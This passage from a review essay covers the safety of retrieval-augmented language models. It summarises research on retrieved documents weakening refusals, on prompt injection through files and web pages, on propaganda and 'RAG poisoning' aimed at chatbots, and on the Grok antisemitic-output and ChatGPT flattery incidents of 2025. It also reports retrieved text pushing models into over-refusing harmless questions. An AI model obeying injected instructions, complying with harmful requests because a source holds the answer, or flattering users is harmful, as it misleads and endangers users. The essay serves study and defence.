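| Qwen, second bias test | 79% | 16% | 58% | 60% |
| LLaMA, XSTest | 98% | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini, XSTest | 96% | – | 85% | 76% |
| Mistral, SafeArena | 86% | 46% | 57% | 70% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that prompt-level mitigation fails, but an operator could reasonably read their full table as evidence that it is a useful but unreliable remedy. Across 60 combinations of model, test and agent, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by an average of 22 percentage points, and the safety prompt restored 10 of those points. The prompt recovered at least half the loss in 30 of the combinations and brought no gain in 10.

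It is less clear what the prompt fixed. Yu and colleagues did not test it on the models without retrieval or measure how often it made agents refuse harmless requests. It may have made the agents more reluctant in general, as many safety prompts do.

They also report that agents built on safety-tuned models often behave less safely than models altered to remove refusals and given no retrieval. Measured by refusal rate, this holds mainly for the bias tests, where removing refusals had sometimes changed little. The altered Mistral, for example, still refused 93% of the first bias test, compared with 95% for the original. On XSTest and SafeArena, every agent in the main comparison refused at least as often as the altered version of its model. But an additional LLaMA agent, which searched Wikipedia by meaning, refused only 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for the altered LLaMA.

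The design lacks the condition that would settle how much of the damage is to safety training. Let A and U be the refusal rates of the original and altered models without retrieval, and A_R and U_R their rates with it. The part of the loss that depends on the removed refusals is

(A − A_R) − (U − U_R)

Yu and colleagues measured A, A_R and U but never gave an altered model retrieval, so U_R is unknown. If an altered model also refused less when it had a source to quote, some of the original model's drop in refusals would not come from its safety training. Zephyr's rate of unsafe responses stayed steady in An and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, which may mean that this share is small, but Zephyr is a different model and the experiment did not measure refusals.

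A model can also answer a question it would otherwise have refused without becoming less safe. Yu and colleagues shortened the questions in the first bias test to make them suitable for searching, for example asking whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A model that has found employment statistics can answer that without endorsing a stereotype. On XSTest, LLaMA's refusal rate fell by 12 points with Wikipedia, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5.

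On SafeArena, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate less in a larger model. The rate fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest Gemma, with 1 billion weights, and from 91% to 70% for the version with 27 billion. Yu and colleagues correctly stress that a gap remains at every size, but it was 58 percentage points in the smaller model and 21 in the larger one, so model size helped more than their emphasis suggests.

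### Documents with the answer, on the subject, or about gardens

In both studies, the search engine selected the documents for each question, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose them themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They used Claude to write harmful questions that a particular Wikipedia article could answer, and tested five open models on 346 of them under four conditions: no documents, the article containing the answer, articles on the same subject without the answer, and random articles on subjects such as botanical gardens.

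The table shows the share of replies that contained the harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automated judges also rated harmfulness by majority vote. Their rates were lower, partly because they did not flag some accurate replies that Indira Saravanan and Fraser thought they probably should have, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. The general pattern was the same. Of the document types, answer-bearing documents produced the highest rate of harmful replies in every model and random ones the lowest. On-topic documents raised Qwen's rate clearly and Phi's slightly,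 while Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed at or below their rates without documents. In one on-topic case, Qwen's reply stated that the documents lacked what the user wanted but still explained how to proceed, which is the second pattern that An and colleagues described.

Refusals in the random condition are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Models given documents were told to answer only from them. A model that follows this instruction will report that an article on gardens contains nothing relevant, whether or not it would have been willing to help. Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted the refusals by reason and found that those citing missing information generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. Such a refusal gives no protection once the search engine finds a page that contains the missing information.

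Their results seem to contradict the earlier finding that safe documents made most models less safe. The questions may explain the difference. The benchmark asks for specific facts, which a related article either contains or lacks. The older set also includes open requests, such as writing a guide or a speech, for which almost any related text offers some material. The models also differ, and each ran only once on the benchmark. The instruction to use only the documents can't explain the difference, because An and colleagues gave it too.

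Model ability does not explain the results either. All five models answered at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when the documents contained the answer, so none was safe merely because it could not extract information from them. The models that answered more of these questions correctly gave fewer harmful answers (r = −0.70), but with five models a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

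### Supplied information, a change of task, or length

Retrieved text could weaken refusals in at least three ways. It could supply harmful information, turn the request into a task unlike those in safety training, or simply make the input longer.

Gemma and Qwen gave the harmful answer three to five times as often when they had the article that contained it. But such articles were rare in ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, and removing unsafe documents seems to do little. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeSearch* on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that they had trained to search. On 313 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the model gave unsafe responses 36.3% of the time. Filtering unsafe documents out of its search results lowered this to 35.2%, and blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31.1%.

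The same paper compared models that always received documents with agents that could choose not to search. The figures are unsafe-response rates on StrongREJECT.

| Model | No retrieval | Documents always added | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

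Three of the four agents were considerably less safe than the model alone, but the largest Qwen was not. Agents were safest on these requests when they did not search and least safe when they sent a harmful query. Zhan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between searching and harm. Part of this correlation must come from compliance leading to searches, since an agent that is already going to comply has more use for search results.

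An experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) supports the idea that the task itself changes the model's behaviour. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* examines systems that divide a question among roles such as planner, web explorer and writer, then combine the results in a report. When the researchers put harmful questions directly to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 9.9% of its replies contained no refusal. Adding a description of one of the roles raised this to 13–22%. Giving the model a task that the role would receive, such as drafting a section, raised it to 51–76%.

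A job title therefore had little effect, while turning the request into a piece of work had a large one. The size of that effect is uncertain because the measure counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a non-refusal, and some subtasks may be so harmless that nobody would expect a refusal. The result can also depend heavily on how refusals are detected. For a complete research system built on Qwen2.5-72B, 77% of replies lacked a refusal phrase, but a language model acting as judge classed only 10% as non-refusals.

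Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect signs of harmfulness and refusal in the model's hidden state. When the model was in the writing role, the classifiers detected harmful material but no sign that the model would refuse. Guo and colleagues found much the same after harmless fine-tuning.

The change of task may also explain why, in the agents that Yu and colleagues built, most of the fall in refusals came with a single retrieved document. Ten documents in each of four rounds of searching added little, and nearly tripling the accuracy of the search did not make matters worse. When the researchers went from no documents to one, they also replaced a plain question with an agent's instructions to search and answer, so either change could be responsible. In the simpler Wikipedia experiment, where the instructions hardly changed, one document was enough to alter behaviour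 and further documents usually made it worse.

Length has the least support as a complete explanation, though nobody has ruled it out as a contributor. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, random documents made models safer, but they were not always long. In the paper's example record, the three random articles total 8,261 characters and the three on-topic ones total 33,864. The article containing the answer has 9,217, so the benchmark is much better for measuring the effect of an answer at a given length than the effect of length itself. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) uses a cleaner design for agents, padding their tasks to comparable lengths with random tokens, unrelated prose or Wikipedia text on the subject. It describes safety mechanisms in long inputs as unstable.

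Retrieved text can also push a model towards refusing. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) pairs harmless and harmful questions with controlled mixtures of harmless and harmful text, and shows that harmful text can lead a model to decline a harmless question. If a customer of the pharmacy asks whether two products both contain paracetamol, the search may return pages about deliberate poisoning, and the assistant may then refuse to answer.

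The evidence best fits a combination of two effects. An answer in the retrieved documents greatly increases the harm a model can do if it complies, and a request to summarise or report makes some models more likely to comply. The size of the second effect depends heavily on the model.

### Newer models with tools

Recent tests still find a loss of safety, but they cover tool use in general more than document retrieval. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models that accept images with and without tools. On every dataset, every model failed to refuse harmful requests more often when it had tools, and the failure rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest average failure rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%, though this change is modest compared with that seen in the Wikipedia agents of 2025.

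*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) shows that refusal rates are an incomplete measure of safety, because a model can refuse far less often without giving more harmful answers. On its own, GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of explicitly harmful requests and gave a harmful answer to 2.7%. Inside DrugAgent, a pharmaceutical research system, it refused only 8.7% and gave a harmful answer to 1.3%.

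An agent can evidently keep a model's good behaviour on direct requests but lose much of its resistance to persistent attacks. When an automated attacker kept revising its requests, it succeeded against GPT-5.5 alone 2% of the time and against each of two chemistry agents using the model 60% of the time. With the older GPT-5.2, the attacker succeeded less often against one of those agents (36%) than against the model alone (56%). Each figure comes from one run on 50 requests, so the margin of error is wide, but not wide enough to explain a rise from 2% to 60%.

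### Training with the search engine attached

If a model stops refusing harmful requests because its safety training never included documents, the obvious remedy is to include them. An and colleagues recommended this, and Zhan and colleagues did it. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with a working search tool on a mix of 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 harmful requests. On ordinary questions, the model receives a reward for a correct answer. On harmful requests, an unsafe answer scores −1.5 and a safe one scores from 1 to 4, depending on how much legitimate help it gives, so a bare refusal scores lower than a reply that offers an alternative. The model receives the retrieved text as input but is never rewarded for producing it.

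Each search query also receives a reward of +1 if it is safe or −3.5 if it is not, scaled by 0.01. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Unsafe, disguised requests | Helpfulness of safe replies (1–4) | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.24 | 54.9% |
| Safety added, no reward for queries | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.36 | 54.7% |
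| Full method | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.65 | 54.9% |

The reward for queries is tiny compared with the reward for the final answer, but it cut the remaining unsafe responses on StrongREJECT from 5.8% to 0.2%, probably because the model receives it when it writes the query and not several steps later. The smaller Qwen improved less, and after the full training it still responded unsafely to 48.9% of disguised requests.

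The training worked largely by keeping the model from searching. On StrongREJECT, the share of replies that involved a search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%. This is sensible behaviour, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how the model handles a troubling document once it has one. The same judge set the training rewards and scored the tests. The harmless questions were trivia, far from the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so the scores do not show whether the model would refuse to search for the symptoms of an overdose.

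Training a model only to search well can weaken its safety in ways that plain harmful requests don't reveal. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models this way. The models still refused such requests about as often as before, and Qwen usually turned them into harmless queries, for instance about the legal consequences of a crime. But when something in the input led the models to search before they could decline, they sent a series of harmful queries, and the safety score of their queries fell by up to about 69% relative to the original models. This weakness resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found.

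Safety on direct requests does not always erode. When Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter agent for correct answers with a different algorithm, GRPO, its unsafe-response rate on StrongREJECT fell from 27.3% to 20.0%. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO did more damage than PPO, but they measured the damage in searches that came before a refusal. A developer who tested only direct requests could therefore see an improvement and miss the new weakness.

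Yang and colleagues traced the change to a direction in the model's hidden state that separates harmful queries from harmless ones. In Qwen, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that governs refusals, which suggests that a model can learn to decline in words without learning to search safely. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query moved towards the harmful end of the direction. Within 200 training steps, query safety returned to the level of the original model, with 0.3% more computation and no loss of accuracy. They used 600 harmful requests to find the direction, but the training needs none. The method also requires access to the hidden states, which a business that rents its model does not have.

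## Rules for obeying and believing sources

Authority is whether the model should follow a source's instructions, and credibility is whether it should believe the source's factual statements. A source can have one without the other. In the pharmacy example, the health service leaflet is the best evidence the assistant has about the daily limit for paracetamol, but its publisher has no right to tell the assistant how to behave. The customer has that right, within the chain's rules, and can ask for a short answer or one in Spanish, but may be wrong about the limit.

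They call for different calculations. An instruction with authority narrows the set of acceptable replies. A factual report changes how likely a claim is to be true:

log-odds(claim | report) = log-odds(claim) + log( P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false) )

The last term measures credibility. It is large for a publisher that seldom prints errors, and zero for one that would print the claim whether or not it was true. It also depends on the subject, so the customer is the best source on how many tablets they have taken but a poor one on how twelve tablets affect the liver.

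A sentence phrased as an order can still be evidence. If a medicine leaflet reads "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours", the assistant should pass this on as good medical advice rather than treat it as a command to itself.

### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text the model was only meant to read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though the user had typed them. This is possible because rules don't reach the model through a separate channel. A model that can only write replies will produce a misleading one, but an agent that can send messages or spend money can do more damage, and the user may never see the text that caused it.

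OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority by default to quoted text, attached files or tool outputs, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. If a web page contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain brand of painkiller, the model may report the instruction but should not treat it as a reason to recommend the brand. The rule applies whether or not the page's author meant harm, so the model doesn't have to work out the author's intent.

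Following the rule reliably is harder than stating it. Even after OpenAI's training on ranked instructions, GPT-5-Mini still failed about 9% of a public injection test. If that failure rate applied independently to each attempt, an agent that met ten attempts would follow at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61%

Most pages contain no such attempt, and an agent's failures are unlikely to be independent of each other. But an agent that reads hundreds of pages a day needs a much lower failure rate than a chatbot that reads five, or firm limits on what it can do without a person's approval.

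### When the user tells the model to obey a file

The default needs exceptions because people sometimes keep instructions in files. For example, a branch manager might upload a document and type "follow the instructions in this file". The file has three steps: list the medicines that expire this month, draft an order to replace them, and email the customer list to an outside address.

The file's steps get their authority only from the manager's message, so they can't have more authority than the manager has. In the set notation used earlier for ranked instructions, the steps join the user's instructions C₂, and the model must still check them against B₁, the replies that the chain's system prompt allows. If the prompt forbids sharing customer data, the third step fails this check.

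If the prompt doesn't mention customer data, the model has to judge what the manager meant. A manager who wrote the file presumably wants all three steps. But if a supplier sent a file with the same wording and the manager only glanced at the first page, the third step may be an injection.

The model can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the manager intended the step, L the loss from sending the list against the manager's wishes, and c the cost of stopping to ask. Asking is better when

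(1 − p)·L > c

If a leak would do 10,000 times as much harm as a short delay, the model should ask unless it is more than 99.99% sure. It can complete the first two steps in the meantime, because the manager can correct a list or a draft order. If the file links to a page of further instructions, that page has no authority, since the manager vouched only for the file.

### Which of two sources a model believes

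Rules about credibility tend to be vaguer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes the latest Model Spec, which directs the assistant to "evidence-based information from reliable sources". The model still has to determine which sources are reliable, and how it does so depends largely on its training.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured those habits in 13 open-weight models. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, events and the like. The two tables in a pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were plausible. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on what they knew about a real newspaper or agency. For each pair, the researchers asked which fact was right and recorded the probability the model gave to answer A, first without sources and then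 with them. The preference is the difference:

P(A | sources) − P(A | no sources)

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability without sources, and 62% when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because many models favour the answer in a particular position.

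All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one marked as having none. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

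An operator can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. The researchers also tested adding the option "Can't be answered". Nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less on conflicts without sources, even though nothing in the input could settle those conflicts.

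### Repetition beats reputation

The ranking no longer held when a weak source's information was repeated. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media, and every model switched to the social media version. Preferences shifted by an average of 33.9 points when two different accounts each supplied the table, and by 30.0 points when one account's table was printed twice. When two accounts were named above a single table, preferences shifted by only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's version.

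The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of independent sources, when they should have done the opposite. When there are two possible answers, an independent source that is right with probability r should add log(r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds of the answer it supports. Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time and each account 70%. The agency adds 2.20, one account 0.85, two independent accounts 1.69 and three 2.54. Three independent accounts should therefore outweigh the agency, but one account should add only 0.85 however often its claim is repeated.

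Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with a method close to context distillation. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, answers from the input without repetition, U. The student learns to give the same answer to U and to a version with one table repeated, R:

L = 0.2·KL(teacher(U) ‖ student(U)) + 0.8·KL(teacher(U) ‖ student(R))

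The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second removes the effect of repetition. Training used only newspapers and named individuals as sources, while testing used government agencies and social media. Training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source competed with a table that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government in that comparison. Its preference for the government over social media grew from 3.4 points to 9.1.

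The result is good, but the test was narrow. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, which chose between two answers without writing out any reasoning. They point out that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their setting. Real collections are harder to clean, because copied stories may be reworded and some apparent duplicates are independent confirmations.

### Ranking by reliability before the model reads

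Trust can also be applied in the retriever, before the model sees any text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

They set λ by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The retriever first collects three times as many documents as it needs, so that the new scores can change which ones reach the model.

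If the leaflet's similarity to the customer's question is 0.70 and the forum post's is 0.82, the post ranks first by similarity alone. With the reliability factor, the leaflet scores 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and the post 0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33, so the leaflet ranks first. No forum post could outrank it, because even a perfect match scores only 0.40. A government page with a similarity of 0.45 scores higher than that.

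This becomes dangerous when the label is wrong. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a batch of tablets and publishes the notice on a new website, which the software labels "unknown". A customer asks whether the batch is safe. The notice has a similarity of 0.92 and scores 0.92 × 0.35 = 0.32. An older government page that describes the product as safe has a similarity of 0.60 and scores 0.54. Correctly labelled as an organisation's report, the notice would have scored 0.64 and come first. If enough general pages outscore the notice, it never reaches the model, and the model cannot recover it by reasoning carefully about the remaining documents.

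Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The increase is a little odd, because they defined relevance by topic alone, and reliable sources are not necessarily more on topic. The reliable documents in this small collection probably happened to fit the queries better.

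Misleading documents' share of the top five fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 1.6 to 1.4 documents per query. Results improved for four queries, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. All ten misleading documents carried accurate labels with a low λ, and the paper acknowledges that an adversary could avoid the penalty by falsely claiming a higher λ.

### A vetted collection or the open web

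A stricter approach lets the model read only approved documents. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares this with open web search on an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

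| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |

The first row doesn't compare the sources fairly, because reviewers could flag a vetted article only for being out of date and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The second row is a fairer comparison and shows the drawback of vetting. The vetted articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they didn't cover a question, the model's output usually stated this. When the model did answer from them, its answers were about as accurate as those from the web, and reviewers more often rated them nearly ready to publish.

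The quality of a web answer was a poor guide to the quality of its sources. Answers with a source that reviewers had flagged addressed the question about as often as the others (90% versus 93%), and the difference in how well they read could be due to chance. Reviewers mostly flagged partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Few answers had two reviewers, so most flags reflect one person's opinion.

The most useful finding for an operator is how little a list of trusted sites in the system prompt changed the model's citations. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of sites to prefer to the web version, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. This measures obedience, not quality, since a site missing from the list may be sound. But an operator who needs answers from certain sites evidently has to enforce that in the search tool. A system prompt can also push a model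 to trust sources less, as xAI's instructions to Grok about the news media did in 2025.

Small technical choices may matter as much as the list. The working service never cited Iceland's public broadcaster in 287 web answers. In the prompt experiment, which used the same model, questions and search tool, the model cited the broadcaster 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The runs differed in how the model formatted its citations, and took place a few days apart.

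### Asking the model to judge

Another option is to have the model rate its sources as it reads. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConflictScore* with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With ten web documents per question, the model answered 82.60% correctly. Its score rose to 85.03% when it answered again after a first pass identified the claims the documents disagreed about. Having it also rate each document's trustworthiness raised the score to 85.19%, a gain of one or two answers on a test of about 800 questions.

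Rating sources one at a time doesn't help much when the credible-looking ones share a mistake. In one of the failures, the model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that the law bans only importing and selling gum. After reviewing the conflict, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents stated that chewing was illegal too.

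Sources often disagree for reasons unrelated to reliability. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) examined web results for 458 questions, chosen because their sources were likely to conflict. In 62 cases some pages were out of date, and the model should prefer the newest. In 115 the sources gave opposing opinions or research findings, and the model should describe both sides. In another 115 the sources answered different parts of the question, and the model should combine them. Only five cases involved misinformation. A rule that always follows the most reputable source would work for those five but fail in many of the others, for instance by choosing an old government page over a recent news report.

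### Planted propaganda

Misinformation is rare in ordinary search results, but some organisations try to put it there. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The network publishes nothing original, and researchers suspected that it was aimed at chatbots. A claim repeated on forty of its sites still has one origin, and this kind of repetition misled the models in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues.

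NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, reports that Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site when asked how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. The site belonged to a network of 13 such outlets reportedly under Chinese government control. When NPR tested a similar question, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and that nobody had publicly audited them.

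Researchers disagree about how often chatbots fail in this way. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises the latest study, which found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits suggested. When the chatbots presented the Kremlin's view, they cast doubt on it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to audits that used too few questions and models. But a small sample only makes the estimated rate uncertain. For the estimate to be too high, the questions must also be unusually difficult, and the questions differed greatly between audits.

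NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories. The think tank Demos, whose results appear in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), tested five models on claims from one Russian organisation under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are topics that mainstream news outlets have barely covered. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's election from four assistants.

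| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | Failure to debunk the story clearly | About 25% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Support for the planted claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Repetition of a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, questions in Russian | Citation of a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| The same, in English | Citation of a hostile-state source | 9.8% |
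| The same, in Latvian | Citation of a hostile-state source | 4.0% |

These figures measure different things. An answer can cite a propaganda site to refute it, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Google objected that many of those answers gave useful context, and that such questions are rare in normal use. Counting refusals as failures also complicates comparisons. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports failure rates of 53% for Chinese chatbots and 24% for Western ones on pro-China falsehoods, but the gap arises mainly because the Chinese chatbots often decline to answer.

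Refusals also distort trends. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%. About half of the 17-point increase across all tests came from the chatbots answering more questions.

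The low and high estimates can both be right if the risk is concentrated in data voids. Suppose 1% of questions fall into a data void, and a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of its answers to those questions and 1% of its answers to the rest. Its overall rate is then 1.7%, which is reassuring for most users but not for someone who asks about an obscure local event. The pharmacy assistant faces the same problem if the only pages about a new supplement come from companies that sell it. Even the most reliable of those pages is a poor source, so the assistant would do better to report that it found no independent evidence.

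### Reliable sources for harmful requests

A request can satisfy every rule about authority and credibility and still be harmful. For example, a user who wants to hurt someone might ask how to do it, and an encyclopedia article might explain. The user is allowed to ask questions, and the article is credible and contains no hidden instructions, so neither kind of rule gives the model a reason to stop. Ranking sources by reliability can make this worse by replacing a muddled forum post with an accurate page. In the earlier retrieval experiments, documents that contained the answer made harmful replies much more common. The reason to refuse has to come from safety training or from a rule about the request itself.

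Trust rules also depend on correct labels. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on sites that look credible. If software classes a fake outlet as established news, a page there with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.68. The formula was meant to rank such pages low, but it would place this one above the health service leaflet, which scores 0.63.

Even a correct label has little effect on a model that hasn't learned to use it. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to assess each retrieved document, identify the kind of conflict and only then answer or decline. They scored the models' refusals from 0 to 1, penalising both unnecessary refusals and failures to decline questions that the documents could not answer. After training on fewer than a thousand examples, every model scored at least 0.826. No untrained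 model scored above 0.429, even with 1,965 words of instructions. Cutting those instructions to 40 words made no measurable difference to the trained models.

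## Two failures of 2025 traced to one layer

Researchers can change one layer of a model on purpose and hold the others fixed. Companies sometimes do much the same by accident in products that millions of people use, and two failures of 2025 came close to being natural experiments of this kind. In April, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI blamed the training. In July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI blamed the bot's instructions. Each explanation is convincing only to the extent that the other layers stayed the same and the failure ended when the company undid the change.

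### Grok's changing instructions

Grok's system prompt had already caused trouble twice that year. In February, users discovered an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI removed it, and its chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Neowin (2025) reported that someone changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing xAI's review process. Grok then brought up unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes, as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

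Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon complained that Grok's answers leaned further to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that one answer described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

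A separate change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the model had restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The congressional *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) says that in the days after 4 July, Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. xAI froze Grok's public account on the evening of 8 July and restored it on Saturday 12 July, when the company apologised, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

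### From instruction to trust to output

xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what changed, and blamed three of the old lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another required it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The last asked for engaging replies that sounded human.

When someone tags Grok under a post, the earlier posts in the thread become part of its input, much like retrieved text. These posts should have no authority over how the model behaves, but the old lines gave them some, because a reply that reflected the tone of a hateful thread would itself be hateful. According to xAI, Grok put consistency with the thread ahead of responding responsibly or refusing. Its replies joined the thread and became input for later ones, which may be why xAI found that the lines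 reinforced any leanings users had already triggered.

The instruction about the media instead affected how much credibility the model gave its sources. A model that treats news reports as biased gives them less weight, so posts on X count for more. xAI's revised prompt, reprinted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, extended the presumption of bias to "media and X users". But xAI did not blame the media instruction for the Hitler posts, and it reported undesired responses only after the old lines had returned.

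The best outside evidence about Grok's prompts comes from the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt. According to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, and about a third had moved to the left. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

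This is close to a controlled experiment, provided the API used the same weights throughout. It shows that the prompts changed Grok's political slant, though not always in the direction Musk wanted. It is weaker evidence about the Hitler posts, because the reporters asked survey questions and did not replay hateful threads.

### Whether training also mattered

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes. Its ablations cannot establish that. If s⁺ is the prompt with the old lines, s⁻ the prompt without them and D the thread, an ablation measures

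P(hateful reply | θ, s⁺, D) − P(hateful reply | θ, s⁻, D)

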